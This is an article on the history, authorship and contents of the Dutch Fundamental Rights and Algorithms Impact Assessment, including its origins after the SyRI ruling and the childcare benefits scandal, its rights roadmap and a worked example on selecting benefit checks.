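# Janneke Gerards and the creation of the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment

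## How the ministry came to commission a rights assessment, 2018 to 2020

The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA; in Dutch, Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes, or IAMA) is a set of questions that a Dutch public body works through before it uses an algorithm that may affect people's rights. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations commissioned it from Utrecht University. Janneke Gerards, professor of fundamental rights law there, wrote the first version in 2021 with Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis of the Utrecht Data School, which researches and teaches how data and algorithms affect society. A second version followed in February 2026, and *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026) lists who wrote each version. Schäfer's *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)* (2021)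 describes the tool as a structured review for people who develop, buy, introduce or monitor an algorithm.

Fundamental rights are the rights that constitutions and treaties guarantee against the state, such as privacy, equal treatment and a fair procedure. The state may interfere with most of these rights if an accessible and foreseeable law allows it, the aim is legitimate, and the interference is proportionate to that aim. To apply this test, a fundamental rights lawyer asks which right a measure affects, how seriously, and whether the reasons for the measure outweigh the harm.

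The trade magazine Computable defines an algorithm as a predetermined logic for carrying out calculations. In government, it may be a fixed rule for calculating a benefit, or a model trained on old cases to identify new ones that look suspicious. An impact assessment examines the likely harm of a plan before anyone decides to go ahead with it. Public bodies already knew the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires for high-risk processing of personal data.

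Gerards came to the subject from the law. She belonged to Utrecht's Montaigne Centre, which studies the rule of law and the administration of justice, and to the university's research programme on institutions for open societies, according to the author note in Vetzo and Gerards (2019), *Algoritme-gedreven technologieën en grondrechten*. She also helped supervise a study of decision-making algorithms by Kulk and van Deursen (2020).

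### The 2018 study and the cabinet's reply

Several Dutch commissions and advisory bodies had already written about technology and the constitution, but mostly about privacy, the secrecy of correspondence and data protection. No systematic legal study of the other rights existed in the Netherlands, and the ministry first turned to Gerards for a "quick scan" that would begin to fill the gap. Gerards, Nehmelman and Vetzo (2018) supplied it in March 2018 as *Algoritmes en grondrechten* ("Algorithms and fundamental rights"). Remco Nehmelman was a professor of public institutional law. Max Vetzo was still a master's student, and Gerards credited him with an important part of the research, according to Utrecht University's *Discriminated by an algorithm*. The ministry (2018) sent the study to parliament that August.

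The three authors studied big data, the Internet of Things (everyday devices that collect and exchange data) and artificial intelligence, which all rely on algorithms. They examined which applications could cause problems for four groups of rights: privacy, equality, freedoms such as expression and association, and procedural rights. They found possible problems for all four, partly because algorithms affect so many parts of life and partly because fundamental rights cover so much. They were reluctant to rank the problems, since the groups overlap and the technology keeps changing, but they identified the most serious ones in equal treatment and procedural rights.

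An algorithm whose data or design is biased against a group will produce biased results, which undermines equal treatment, and the people affected have a hard time finding out on what grounds the system distinguished between them. Bias can also affect other rights, since a skewed risk profile might keep someone out of an association, a demonstration or a political party. Procedural rights suffer when algorithms are opaque, because people cannot properly contest a decision without knowing what it rests on, and they start at a disadvantage in court. The authors therefore wanted the legislature, the administration and the courts to make algorithms more neutral and transparent. They also listed less urgent matters, including personal autonomy when smart technology predicts and steers behaviour, and the protection of the home against smart household devices.

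In the ministry's reply of 28 March 2019, Kajsa Ollongren, the minister of the Interior, praised the study on behalf of the cabinet and accepted both of its main findings. She looked for remedies largely in data protection law. The GDPR restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and religion, gives people access to their own data, and requires a DPIA, which in her view could help catch discrimination early. She also announced research into how anti-discrimination law and data protection law fit together, and a toolbox for responsible innovation in government. She did not yet plan a separate rights assessment for algorithms.

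Gerards gives a shorter account of this history in Viktorija Morozovaite's interview *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment* (2025). She recalls that the ministry was setting up a programme on the risks of algorithms, first needed an inventory, and then asked her for an assessment tool as a follow-up. She says public authorities became alert to the problem around 2020. Her sequence is right, but two years passed between the inventory and the first official mention of the tool, and for most of that time the ministry had other instruments in mind.

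### A call for a binding test

On 8 October 2019 the cabinet sent parliament three letters about AI. Ollongren's policy letter on AI, public values and human rights (2019) described the risks to six values, from non-discrimination to a fair trial. She endorsed "human-centred AI", the European phrase for systems that respect human rights in their purpose, design and use, but conceded that the existing concepts were too abstract and general to show developers how to build a particular right into a system. The ministry would therefore work out "system principles" in concrete cases, starting with non-discrimination. She thought it was too early to judge whether control mechanisms such as standards and audits were effective or desirable, let alone to make them compulsory.

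Sander Dekker, the minister for Legal Protection, assessed the law more bluntly in one of the companion letters (Dekker, 2019). In the cabinet's view, existing rules, including the GDPR, did not fit algorithmic data analysis closely enough to contain its risks. He opted for guidelines first, because they could change with the technology, and legislation later.

In its *Reactie Amnesty Brief regering AI, publieke waarden en mensenrechten* (2019), a letter to MPs dated 28 November, Amnesty International objected that the minister was doing too little by relying on dialogue, media literacy, self-regulation and international talks. It also said the minister had not addressed discrimination in buying AI systems and in deciding to use them. Amnesty asked for a binding human rights test, which institutions and companies would carry out before procurement, design, development and use, and again while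 the system was running. The test would also cover social and economic rights.

Nevin Özütok, an MP for the green party GroenLinks, put the proposal to the government on 4 December, in a committee debate with only three MPs present. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020) records that Raymond Knops, by then minister of the Interior, had not seen Amnesty's letter. On the binding test, he replied that the GDPR already required a privacy impact assessment whenever an AI application used personal data, which in effect served the same purpose. This overstated the law, which requires such an assessment only where the risk is high, and left out algorithms that use no personal data. When Özütok pressed him on a related point, Knops promised to study the letter and reply in writing.

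Two weeks later, in a letter of 20 December 2019, Knops and Dekker sent parliament further advice in favour of a new assessment. It came from the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, which the ministry had asked how well regulators supervised government algorithms. The consultants wanted public bodies to carry out an impact assessment before deciding to use an algorithm, and to be able to consult the regulator about any remaining risks. They saw no need for a separate algorithm regulator or for a duty to report far-reaching algorithms.

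### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a government system for finding benefit fraud. Municipalities and agencies could ask for a SyRI project in a particular area. The government then linked personal data on work, benefits, taxes, housing, debts and other matters from several public bodies and ran a risk model on it. If a person's data matched the model's indicators, the system produced a risk report on them, and officials could start an investigation. The state did not disclose the model or its indicators, and the law did not require it to tell people that a report about them existed.

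A group of civil society organisations sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But Article 8 requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on private life, and they held that the legislation did not strike one because it made the system too hard to inspect and verify. They considered discrimination only as part of this point and made no separate finding of it. They observed that the authorities had used SyRI in so-called problem districts, and that it might pick people out by low income or migration background. The state had disclosed too little for them to tell whether it had dealt with that risk.

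Gerards told Morozovaite that SyRI caused a great deal of debate because it had discriminatory aspects, and that non-discrimination suddenly became relevant while everyone was thinking about data protection. She was describing the public debate, and her memory of it is plausible, although the court struck down the legislation on privacy and transparency grounds, not for discrimination. Two months before the ruling, for example, Knops had answered Özütok's question about human rights in general by pointing to a privacy instrument. The relevance of non-discrimination can hardly have been new to Gerards in 2020, since she and her co-authors had named equal treatment as one of the two most serious problems in 2018.

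### From exploring to commissioning

Knops answered in writing on 13 March 2020, five weeks after the judgment. In the letter (2020), which Dekker also signed, the ministers mention SyRI once, as a case in which a court had stressed transparency, and do not connect it with any new assessment. Elsewhere, in the reply to Amnesty, they wrote that the ministry was exploring a human rights impact assessment to help public bodies identify and address the effects of a technology at an early stage. On the next page, they wrote that the ministry was "developing" the assessment to find and reduce risks, including discrimination. This is the earliest clear sign of FRAIA in the parliamentary papers.

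The ministers planned a narrower assessment than Amnesty had asked for. It was meant for public bodies, and they would consider only later whether companies could use it too. They did not promise to make it binding.

It is less certain what changed between December and March. Knops may have reconsidered after reading Amnesty's letter. The consultants' advice also supported such a tool, and officials may have had the idea before the letter or the advice. Özütok's question explains why the ministry announced the tool when it did, but not necessarily why it decided to create it. Gerards mentions neither Amnesty nor parliament. She says the ministry saw public institutions adopting big data and AI without being fully aware of the risks, and wanted them to do so responsibly.

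For a while the government seemed to be planning two assessments. *Reactie op het onderzoek ‘Toezicht op het gebruik van algoritmen’*, the cabinet's response of 20 April 2020 to the consultants, rejected a duty to report far-reaching algorithms and chose to develop an "algorithm impact assessment" instead. The consultants had argued that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to decide which algorithms were far-reaching enough to report, and that a report would not show whether the algorithm complied with the law. The cabinet agreed, and promised to look into merging the new assessment with existing ones. It is unclear whether the cabinet ever planned this as a separate tool. In an overview of June 2021, FRAIA is the cabinet's only impact assessment of its own and is listed under oversight, so the two plans had probably become one.

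During a debate on institutional racism on 1 July 2020, Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks and four other party leaders and MPs tabled a motion asking the government to investigate how risk profiles contributed to ethnic profiling. Parliament adopted it. Ollongren, back as minister, replied on 9 July that much of this work was already under way. In her letter (2020) she pointed to the 2018 study and the policy letter of October 2019, and called the human rights impact assessment an important part of the policy in that letter. However, the main text of the October letter announces the system principles and no impact assessment. Ollongren expected the assessment to be ready early in 2021. On 20 November, Dekker and three colleagues (2020) again promised it, for the first quarter of 2021.

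The exact date of the commission to Utrecht is missing from these letters. In July, Ollongren named Tilburg University as the developer of the system principles but did not name a developer for the assessment. Gerards recalls that the ministry initially wanted a tool only about fundamental rights, but the plan soon became broader.

### The childcare benefits scandal

FRAIA appeared in 2021, the year a Dutch cabinet fell over the childcare benefits scandal, but the timing alone does not show that it was a response to the scandal. The benefit covers part of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. To choose which applications to check, the authority used a model that gave each one a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores by hand. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had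 Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory.

Officials used the model to help decide whom to check. Much of the harm came afterwards, when people applied a harsh reading of the law. The tax authority reclaimed whole years of benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes or missing documents, and wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. On 17 December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

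By then the ministry had been working on the assessment for at least nine months. It had told parliament in March 2020 that it was exploring one, and had given a delivery date in July and November, so the committee's report cannot have started the project. The wider affair is harder to rule out as a cause, because it was in the news well before the report. In the December 2019 debate, Knops mentioned that the Court of Audit was about to investigate benefits. But in their letters of March, July and November 2020, the ministers gave the risks of algorithms to human rights, chiefly discrimination, as the reason for the assessment and did not mention the affair.

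The scandal changed what parliament asked for. After the committee's report, MPs tabled several motions linking the affair to the rules on algorithms, and the cabinet answered some of them in a letter of 10 June 2021. One motion by Farid Azarkan, leader of the party Denk, called for a statutory framework for AI. Parliament adopted another of his motions, which led the cabinet to set up a committee of legal and ethical experts to test its guidelines on data analysis. MPs also pressed the government to be more open about which algorithms it used. In 2019 Ollongren had thought it too early for obligations, but the ministers now wrote of urgency and announced additional legal safeguards.

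In the same letter, the ministers reported separately on FRAIA as one of three tools that had come out of the October 2019 policy, alongside the non-discrimination principles and a code for good digital administration. The scandal did not visibly speed up FRAIA's delivery, which had slipped from the first quarter of 2021 to the end of June. All three tools were voluntary. Amnesty's demand for a binding test remained unresolved, and parliament returned to it with a motion in 2022.

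## Drafting the assessment: the lawyers' part and the Data School's part

Gerards told Morozovaite that she had soon concluded a broader tool would be "much more useful" than the pure rights test the ministry had first requested. She wanted to include elements of ethical and responsible AI, and to use findings from political science and governance studies about how public bodies reach legitimate and sound decisions. She partnered with the Utrecht Data School to design something workable, and the ministry agreed.

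Her description of FRAIA suggests why the narrower test would not have been enough, though she does not explain this herself. A team cannot judge whether an interference with a right is proportionate until it knows what the algorithm is for, how well it is likely to work and whether something less intrusive would do. With a purely legal test, the team would have taken those answers for granted. With FRAIA, it first defines its aims, then uses them in the fundamental rights roadmap to decide whether it can justify the interference.

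Gerards was describing work she had finished some time before. The interview appeared in 2025 but must have taken place between late 2022 and mid-2024, because she mentions ChatGPT as new and says that everyone is waiting for the final text of the EU AI Act.

Iris Muis gives a different account of the beginning in the Centre for Digital Humanities' November 2022 interview, *Data School as ethical guide for the digital government*. In her account, the ministry issued a general request in 2020 for an AI impact assessment, and it selected a proposal that she, Gerards, Schäfer and Vankan had written together. That would mean the Data School was involved before the ministry had chosen anyone, whereas Gerards says she was asked personally and the collaboration followed. Both accounts can be right if the ministry approached Gerards, she widened the plan and found partners, and the four then submitted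 a formal proposal. The ministers' letters support Gerards on the original scope, since from March 2020 they announced a human rights impact assessment. Muis is the only source for the selection.

### The Data School and its three authors

The Data School grew out of Utrecht's Department of Media and Culture Studies. Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities that students there wanted more digital humanities, because the department taught digital culture without researching what happened on online platforms. Schäfer and a student, Thomas Boeschoten, set up a practical course, and the School dates from 2013. The department could not afford the extra teaching time, so they looked for outside partners, who brought money, research questions and data.

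Because of this arrangement, each of the School's projects has to produce something the partner can use immediately, such as a report, a workshop or a guide. The researchers turn the results into academic publications afterwards, usually without further money from the partner. In *Investigating the Datafied Society*, Schäfer, van Es and Muis call this approach "entrepreneurial research" and defend it as a remedy for the humanities' reputed weakness in engaging with society and applying their findings. The ministry wanted a practical tool for officials, which made it a typical client.

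The Data School's researchers began with data research and took up data ethics because, in projects with partners, they kept running into limits, or into places where they thought there should be limits, and needed a framework for such cases. "Data science" is therefore a poor label for what the School contributed. Its link with the natural sciences came later, in March 2022, when it joined the university's Centre for Digital Humanities, which the science and humanities faculties run together. Schäfer, the School's co-founder, was an assistant professor of media and culture studies when FRAIA appeared. According to Utrecht University's *We want to take part in shaping the digital society*, he has since become an associate professor in the science faculty, which may be where the label comes from.

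Muis has a bachelor's degree in law and a master's in conflict studies and human rights, so Gerards was not the only author with legal training. Muis had worked at the Data School since about 2015 and became its team leader in September 2022. Utrecht University's *I.M. (Iris) Muis* lists a 2021 article she wrote with Karin van Es and Daniel Everts on gendered language and the harm that search algorithms on job sites can cause.

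Vankan's background was the closest to technical. He studied innovation sciences in Eindhoven, a programme about social problems and the role of technology in them, and joined the consultancy Dialogic in December 2011 (Dialogic, *Arthur Vankan*, 2011). According to his current Dialogic profile, his work includes policy research on innovation and digitalisation, some work on developing AI applications, and lecturing on AI.

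Vankan's position in 2021 is unclear. FRAIA gives his affiliation as Utrecht University, and Data School's *Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA)* describes all four authors as current or former employees there. But Dialogic's *Development Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2022) presents FRAIA as something the consultancy developed with the university. He probably worked for both.

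### DEDA as a model

Muis says the work on FRAIA went quickly because the School had already built a similar instrument, the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA). The School developed it in 2015, when data ethics was only just emerging as a field. DEDA is a toolkit that takes officials step by step through the ethical aspects of a data project by having them discuss it. Aline Franzke, Muis and Schäfer call it "dialogical" in the title of their 2021 article. More than fifty government organisations have used DEDA, according to DataFest's speaker biography, *Iris Muis*.

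FRAIA has the same basic form. A team discusses a series of questions in order and records its answers and the main reasons for them. The English edition, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), introduces it as a tool for discussion and decision-making and indicates who should join in for each question, which may be a data scientist, a legal adviser, the project leader or even a citizen panel. The drafters did not have to supply the technical knowledge about each algorithm, because they left those answers to the data scientists and developers on the team. "Everyone involved needs to be at the table," Muis said of FRAIA in a magazine interview reproduced in Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible*.

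The authors probably took their method from DEDA, given the resemblance and Muis's remark about speed. Gerards also mentions DEDA when she explains why she turned to the School. There is less reason to think the authors copied DEDA's questions, and the English edition's literature list includes no publication about DEDA. FRAIA also sets legal conditions that discussion cannot remove. For example, a public body cannot use an algorithm that is likely to affect fundamental rights and has no adequate basis in law.

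### Judges, civil servants and governance research

Gerards explains the value of the written answers by comparing civil servants to judges. An official may have an intuitive idea of why an algorithm would be useful and what it should look like. After the official has answered questions about it, discussed them with colleagues and written the answers down, the idea may look less convincing, and the team may decide differently. Gerards thinks judges go through the same exercise when they deliberate and then write out the reasons for a judgment. The Data School's discussion method and her legal method suited each other well because both require people to give reasons to others.

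Governance research helped determine the order of the questions. Gerards says the team studied public governance theory and research on how public authorities and civil servants behave. She knew that officials can be wary of paperwork and of instruments that change how they work, so the team tried to follow the steps officials would take anyway when making policy, and mainly added the duty to record their answers.

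Some of this research appears in the notes to the English edition. In the passage on responsibilities, the authors warn that administrators may decide about an algorithm without proper political control and that the citizen's perspective may be lost. They cite Albert Meijer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, who study public administration. For the idea of public values, they cite a 2000 report by the Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government. Schäfer had published with Meijer in 2013, so he may have brought in part of this literature, although Gerards speaks only of what "we" looked into.

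The authors also built FRAIA around existing tools. They consulted the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework for assessing algorithms as fully as they could. They added links to that framework, the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI and guidance on the DPIA. Muis said no such overview of the relevant Dutch frameworks had existed before.

### Who wrote which part

The published credits do not show who wrote which parts of the text. Gerards and colleagues list only the four names for the 2021 version, as does the English edition. The order of the names after Gerards also varies. Schäfer is second in the official editions but last in the entry on his own website, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten & Algoritmen (IAMA)* (2021).

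Gerards presumably wrote the fundamental rights roadmap in Part 4, and the Data School wrote Parts 1 to 3, on the purpose, the data and algorithm, and the use of its results. The notes partly support this. One note, which appears to belong to the roadmap, lists three works that the text loosely draws on. Two are by Gerards, including her 2002 model for assessing cases of equal treatment. The third, a 2020 article by H.L. Janssen, set out an approach to a fundamental rights impact assessment for automated decisions, so FRAIA had a predecessor in legal scholarship as well as in DEDA.

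However, legal material also appears outside Part 4. The question about the legal basis in Part 1 applies the European Convention on Human Rights and refers to Gerards for details. An annex on ways to prevent or reduce harm draws on Janssen again, and on a 2021 study of algorithmic discrimination in Europe by Gerards and Raphaële Xenidis. Dividing the work by expertise is therefore safer than dividing it by part. Gerards probably supplied the legal reasoning throughout, and the Data School authors probably supplied most of the format and the questions about data and algorithms. Either side could have drafted the passages on governance.

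### Practice tests

Gerards says the team ran several practice tests before the release to see how FRAIA would work in real settings. According to Muis, they spent four months testing the prototype very intensively with government organisations. Neither names the organisations or describes what the team changed as a result.

Gerards calls the results so far "quite positive", but she is judging her own design and gives no figures. The Data School also has an interest in FRAIA's success, since it offers a training day and experienced moderators to organisations that use it. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) is much more informative because it evaluates 15 projects, but those came later and were separate from the tests of the prototype.

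### When FRAIA appeared

Sources give several dates for the first version. The earliest, 25 February 2021, appears in the government web address that Straatman and colleagues cite for the Dutch text. It cannot be the release date, because on 3 June Knops, then state secretary for the Interior, wrote that the ministry would publish FRAIA "soon". He was replying to parliamentary questions about a Rotterdam algorithm for estimating the risk of welfare fraud (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021). A week later, the ministry told parliament that Utrecht University was still developing FRAIA and would probably finish at the end of June. The February date would fit a prototype about to begin four months of tests, but it could also be a filing error.

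Muis's list of publications gives a second web address, containing the date 31 July 2021, for the English edition. That edition did not yet exist, so the date more likely comes from the Dutch original, which fits well with delivery at the end of June. Schäfer's website gives December 2021, perhaps because he added the entry then. The university's announcement is undated, but it mentions an Amnesty report of 21 October 2021, so it must date from then or later.

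Most likely, the authors delivered the text around the end of June, the ministry put it online during the summer, and the university publicised it in the autumn or winter. It is only reasonably firm that FRAIA came out after 10 June 2021 and no later than December. The English edition is dated March 2022, and Digital Government's *Dutch Impact Assessment for Algorithms available in English* (2022) announced it on 17 May.

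### The two companion tools

The ministry presented two other tools alongside FRAIA in June 2021. One was a guideline on non-discrimination, which was developed from Ollongren's system principles and finished in January 2021. It gives developers an overview of equality law, with examples of direct and indirect discrimination, and turns the legal rules into design principles. Developers can use it to find and remove discriminatory patterns in data while they are still building a system.

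The other companion was the Code for Good Digital Public Administration, which Meijer and others wrote at parliament's request. It covers digitalisation in general and groups its principles and values under democracy, the rule of law and the government's capacity to act. It also proposes steps organisations can take to protect public values and human rights.

FRAIA combines some functions of the guideline and the Code. Like the guideline, it applies to a particular system, but it covers all fundamental rights and every stage from the first plan to use and supervision. It refers users to the guideline for more help with bias in data, and instructs them to answer the questions in Part 1 with the Code in mind. The ministers knew that the three tools overlapped, and promised to spend the next year trying them out with ministries, agencies and local authorities and working out how they fitted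 together.

The Rotterdam case shows the problem with leaving FRAIA, the guideline and the Code voluntary. The city's audit office had found that tools for identifying ethical risks were lacking or that staff made too little use of them. FRAIA could provide a tool but could not make staff use it. Knops told the two MPs that municipalities were responsible for obeying the law and keeping track of their algorithms. He also admitted that he had no overview of the algorithms they used, so the ministry could not know how many needed an assessment. His successor still listed all three as aids in a July 2022 letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2022). She wanted to find out how public bodies used such tools in practice and whether the government should streamline them.

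## What the 2021 text asks a public body to do

A public body should complete FRAIA before it adopts or changes an algorithm, but it can also use the assessment to reflect on an algorithm already in use. The March 2022 English edition from the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations contains 57 questions in four parts: 8 on why the body wants an algorithm, 23 on the data and the algorithm, 19 on how people will use the results, and 7 that make up the fundamental rights roadmap.

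If the roadmap leads to a negative assessment, the team looks for alternatives or for measures to reduce the harm, then repeats the process. The team has completed FRAIA successfully only when it has answered every question satisfactorily and the rights assessment is positive.

### Who takes part

The client who commissions the algorithm is primarily responsible for having FRAIA carried out. The English edition lists 16 roles and marks the parts in which each is needed. The project leader and the legal adviser take part throughout, as does the domain expert, an employee who knows the field in which the algorithm will operate. Others join for the questions they can answer. For example, the client discusses the legal basis with the legal adviser, while the data scientist, the developer and the person in charge of the data discuss bias. Someone from human resources helps answer whether the organisation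 has enough qualified staff to manage the algorithm, now and in the future.

This division is practical because a lawyer cannot estimate how often an algorithm will be wrong, and a developer should not decide alone how many errors a benefits office can accept. Each part begins with space for the participants' names and functions, so later readers can see who answered.

Citizens have a weaker position. A citizen panel or an interest group may "possibly" join the discussion of the problem, the objectives, the public values and the effects. Gerards and her co-authors also call it desirable to involve citizens in the later stages, including the rights assessment, where possible and relevant. But for the roadmap they list only the project leader, the domain expert and the legal adviser, so the people whose rights are at stake may be absent when the team weighs those rights.

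### From the problem to the use of the results

In Part 1, the team describes the problem and explains why it needs an algorithm to solve it, since a non-digital method might work as well. The team then states its objective as concretely as possible, because it will later measure the algorithm against that objective. "Protection of national security" is too vague, for example, and the authors suggest adding something like an automated analysis of indicators of terrorism risk at specific locations. Saving money is also an acceptable objective, and one of the authors' examples is reducing the workload enough to cut four full-time posts.

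The team also names the public values that are reasons to use the algorithm and those that may suffer from it. At this stage it only notes any conflict between them. The remaining topics are the legal basis and responsibilities. The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment rules out any algorithm that lacks a legal basis or for which the body cannot adequately secure the responsibilities of those involved. It also asks for a rough exit strategy, because an organisation deep into a project may feel that it can no longer turn back.

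Part 2 has eight questions on data and fifteen on the algorithm. One is which assumptions and biases the data contain. The text illustrates the danger with a neural network trained to tell huskies from wolves. The training pictures were split equally between the two, but the wolves usually stood in snow and the huskies on grass. The data were therefore balanced but still biased, and the network learned to recognise the background.

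Another question is how often the algorithm is wrong. The team has to distinguish false positives, where the algorithm reports something that is not there, from false negatives, where it misses something that is there. In a test for a fatal disease, 99% accuracy means little if the remaining 1% are sick people whom the algorithm classifies as healthy. The team must therefore also decide whether the accuracy is acceptable for the intended use, which is not a purely technical matter.

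Part 3 begins by claiming that an algorithm has no undesired effects in itself, and that such effects always come from its use, its context or the decisions people base on its output. This goes too far, since a badly chosen data set can cause harm that no user notices, as Part 2 makes clear. But it explains why 19 questions are about use. They cover what role people play in decisions based on the output, how the organisation enables them to decide responsibly, and what auditors and regulators can do about the algorithm, such as making recommendations or cutting its budget.

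*Algoritmes in actie*, a Data School booklet (van den Berg and van Berkel, 2025), applies the questions about accuracy and human involvement to parking scan cars. These cars photograph number plates, and software checks whether the driver has paid or holds a permit. One woman kept receiving fines from a city she had never visited, because the cars misread another vehicle's dented plate as hers. The booklet describes a procedure in which staff examine a case before issuing a fine. If they did so here, they missed the same error repeatedly, so it is not enough to know that a human is involved.

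### Why a DPIA cannot replace FRAIA

The 2021 text leaves much of the detail to the tools it links to. It refers teams to the government's information security baseline for data security, and suggests that they base the discussion of transparency mainly on existing guidelines. Many of these documents are available only in Dutch, which makes the English edition less useful abroad.

A team can copy answers between FRAIA and a DPIA, but FRAIA states that a DPIA cannot replace it, since the law does not always require a DPIA and a DPIA mainly covers personal data. FRAIA cannot replace a DPIA either. Where the law requires a DPIA, the body must finish it before processing the data, and if large risks remain, it must consult the data protection authority.

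The scan car illustrates the difference. According to van den Berg and van Berkel, one municipality carried out both assessments. It used the DPIA to address the privacy risks, and it cannot link a scanned plate to a person. However, the car does not recognise a disabled parking permit behind the windscreen, so permit holders regularly receive wrongful fines. Some municipalities have tried digital permits linked to a number plate, but holders must register again in each municipality and change the plate whenever they travel in a different car. Better data protection would not help them, because the problem is unequal treatment.

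Organizations still spend extra time on the overlap. Gerards told Morozovaite that doing both assessments could be "a real burden on organizations" and that she would like to align them better.

### The fundamental rights roadmap

The roadmap has seven steps, and the team goes through them separately for every right the algorithm may affect.

**Fundamental right.** The team identifies the rights at stake using Annex 1, which divides them into rights relating to the person, freedoms, equality rights and procedural rights. These four clusters contain 31 smaller groups, from the privacy of the home to the right to strike. The list is long because, as Gerards explained to Morozovaite, civil servants usually think of privacy and easily overlook non-discrimination and procedural rights. Every team must check at least equal treatment, personal data, and procedural rights including good administration.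 The annex also covers social and economic rights, which Amnesty had wanted in a human rights test in 2019. The English version mistakenly lists elections, voting and petitions next to the right to reasonable accommodation, which requires adjustments for people with disabilities. These items were evidently copied from the table of political rights, and the mistake could matter in the scan car case.

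**Specific legislation.** The team then looks for laws that regulate the right in more detail. If a law covers every kind of restriction, as the GDPR does for data protection, the team applies that law and skips the remaining steps for that right. This is why the data protection row in the sample form only refers to the DPIA. Under equal treatment law, direct discrimination, such as selecting people by nationality, is lawful only under exceptions listed in the legislation. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion places a disproportionate burden on a protected group. The assessment's example is language, which can disadvantage people of foreign origin. Such a criterion needs a justification that roughly follows the rest of the roadmap.

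To define how serious the interference is, the team gives it a colour: red for serious, yellow for medium and green for less serious. The choice depends on how far the algorithm affects the core of the right, meaning the values the right protects. In the 2021 text's example of freedom of movement during the Covid-19 pandemic, a full lockdown enforced by fines is red, a partial one with fines for breaking certain rules is yellow, and a duty to report an event is green. The colour determines how strict the team must be in the later steps, although the text acknowledges that no colour is objectively correct.

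**Objectives.** Here the team brings in the objectives it set in Part 1.

**Suitability.** The team estimates whether the algorithm will achieve its objectives, compared with the current way of working. This is an empirical question, and a red code requires much more rigorous evidence than a green one.

**Necessity and subsidiarity.** Subsidiarity means choosing the least harmful option that will achieve the goal. The team considers other algorithms, non-algorithmic methods and the measures in Annex 2, such as reweighting the data, limiting a trial to a small data set, or ending the legal permission on a fixed date. If it chooses such a measure, it repeats the roadmap to check whether the harm is reduced.

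**Balancing and proportionality.** Finally, the team asks whether the objectives are important enough to justify the remaining interference. The text gives no formula, only the principle that a more serious interference needs more important objectives.

### The resemblance to a court's reasoning

The steps follow the test that European courts apply to restrictions of rights, including its division of proportionality into suitability, necessity and a final balance. FRAIA covers the legal basis in Part 1 and explains this for lawyers who might notice its absence from the roadmap. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court likewise considered the legal basis for the interference and its seriousness, necessity, proportionality and subsidiarity.

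The roadmap is the part of FRAIA that best fits Gerards's comparison of officials with judges, who must also explain their decisions in writing. She told Morozovaite that teamwork adds some "intersubjectivity", because the members have to agree on the outcome or at least agree to disagree. If something goes wrong later, they can trace where in the process it happened.

A judge is independent and hears both sides, whereas a FRAIA team assesses its own organisation's plan, often without hearing from anyone who might object to it. But the team has an advantage over a court because it can change the plan before it harms anyone.

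### An invented example

A fictitious city checks 500 benefit recipients each year for errors in their payments. It can select them at random, with an algorithm that uses language as a variable, or with the same algorithm without that variable. Non-native speakers make up 20% of recipients, so a random selection should include about 100 of them.

| | Random selection | Algorithm with language | Algorithm without language |
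|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found in 500 checks | 25 | 60 | 50 |
| Non-native speakers' share of checks | about 20% | 45% | 25% |
| Non-native speakers checked | about 100 | 225 | 125 |

Suppose the team has established a legal basis and decided that officials will judge every case themselves. It first considers the version with the language variable. The rights affected include equal treatment, data protection, an effective remedy and probably social security. The team handles data protection in a DPIA. It has to assess equal treatment under the rules on indirect discrimination, because selecting by language burdens people of foreign origin more heavily.

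Red is a better rating of the seriousness than yellow, although some members might argue for yellow because a check is not a penalty. Even if all 60 errors concerned non-native speakers, the city would still needlessly investigate 165 other non-native speakers, more than the total number it would check at random. In the ministry's English edition, a fictitious algorithm to combat social security fraud also receives red for indirect discrimination. It receives green for the right to an effective remedy because people can still challenge the decision.

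The objective is to correct wrong payments and use staff time well. The algorithm seems suitable because it raises the proportion of checks that find an error from 5% to 12%, a difference too large to be chance. With a red code, though, the team should also find out whether the errors are large or trivial, and whether the training data came from earlier checks that focused on particular neighbourhoods, in which case the algorithm may partly have learned where officials used to look.

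The language variable fails at the necessity step. Without it, the algorithm still finds 25 of the 35 extra errors and selects 100 fewer non-native speakers. The gap between 60 and 50 errors could also be chance, so one year's figures do not prove that the variable helps. The Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment sets no fixed rule for a milder method that works slightly less well, but it treats unresolved doubts about necessity as a very good reason to consider abandoning an algorithm with a red or yellow code. The team should drop the variable. It should also consider clearer forms in several languages, which might prevent some errors, and a larger random sample, although the city would need about 1,000 random checks to find 50 errors.

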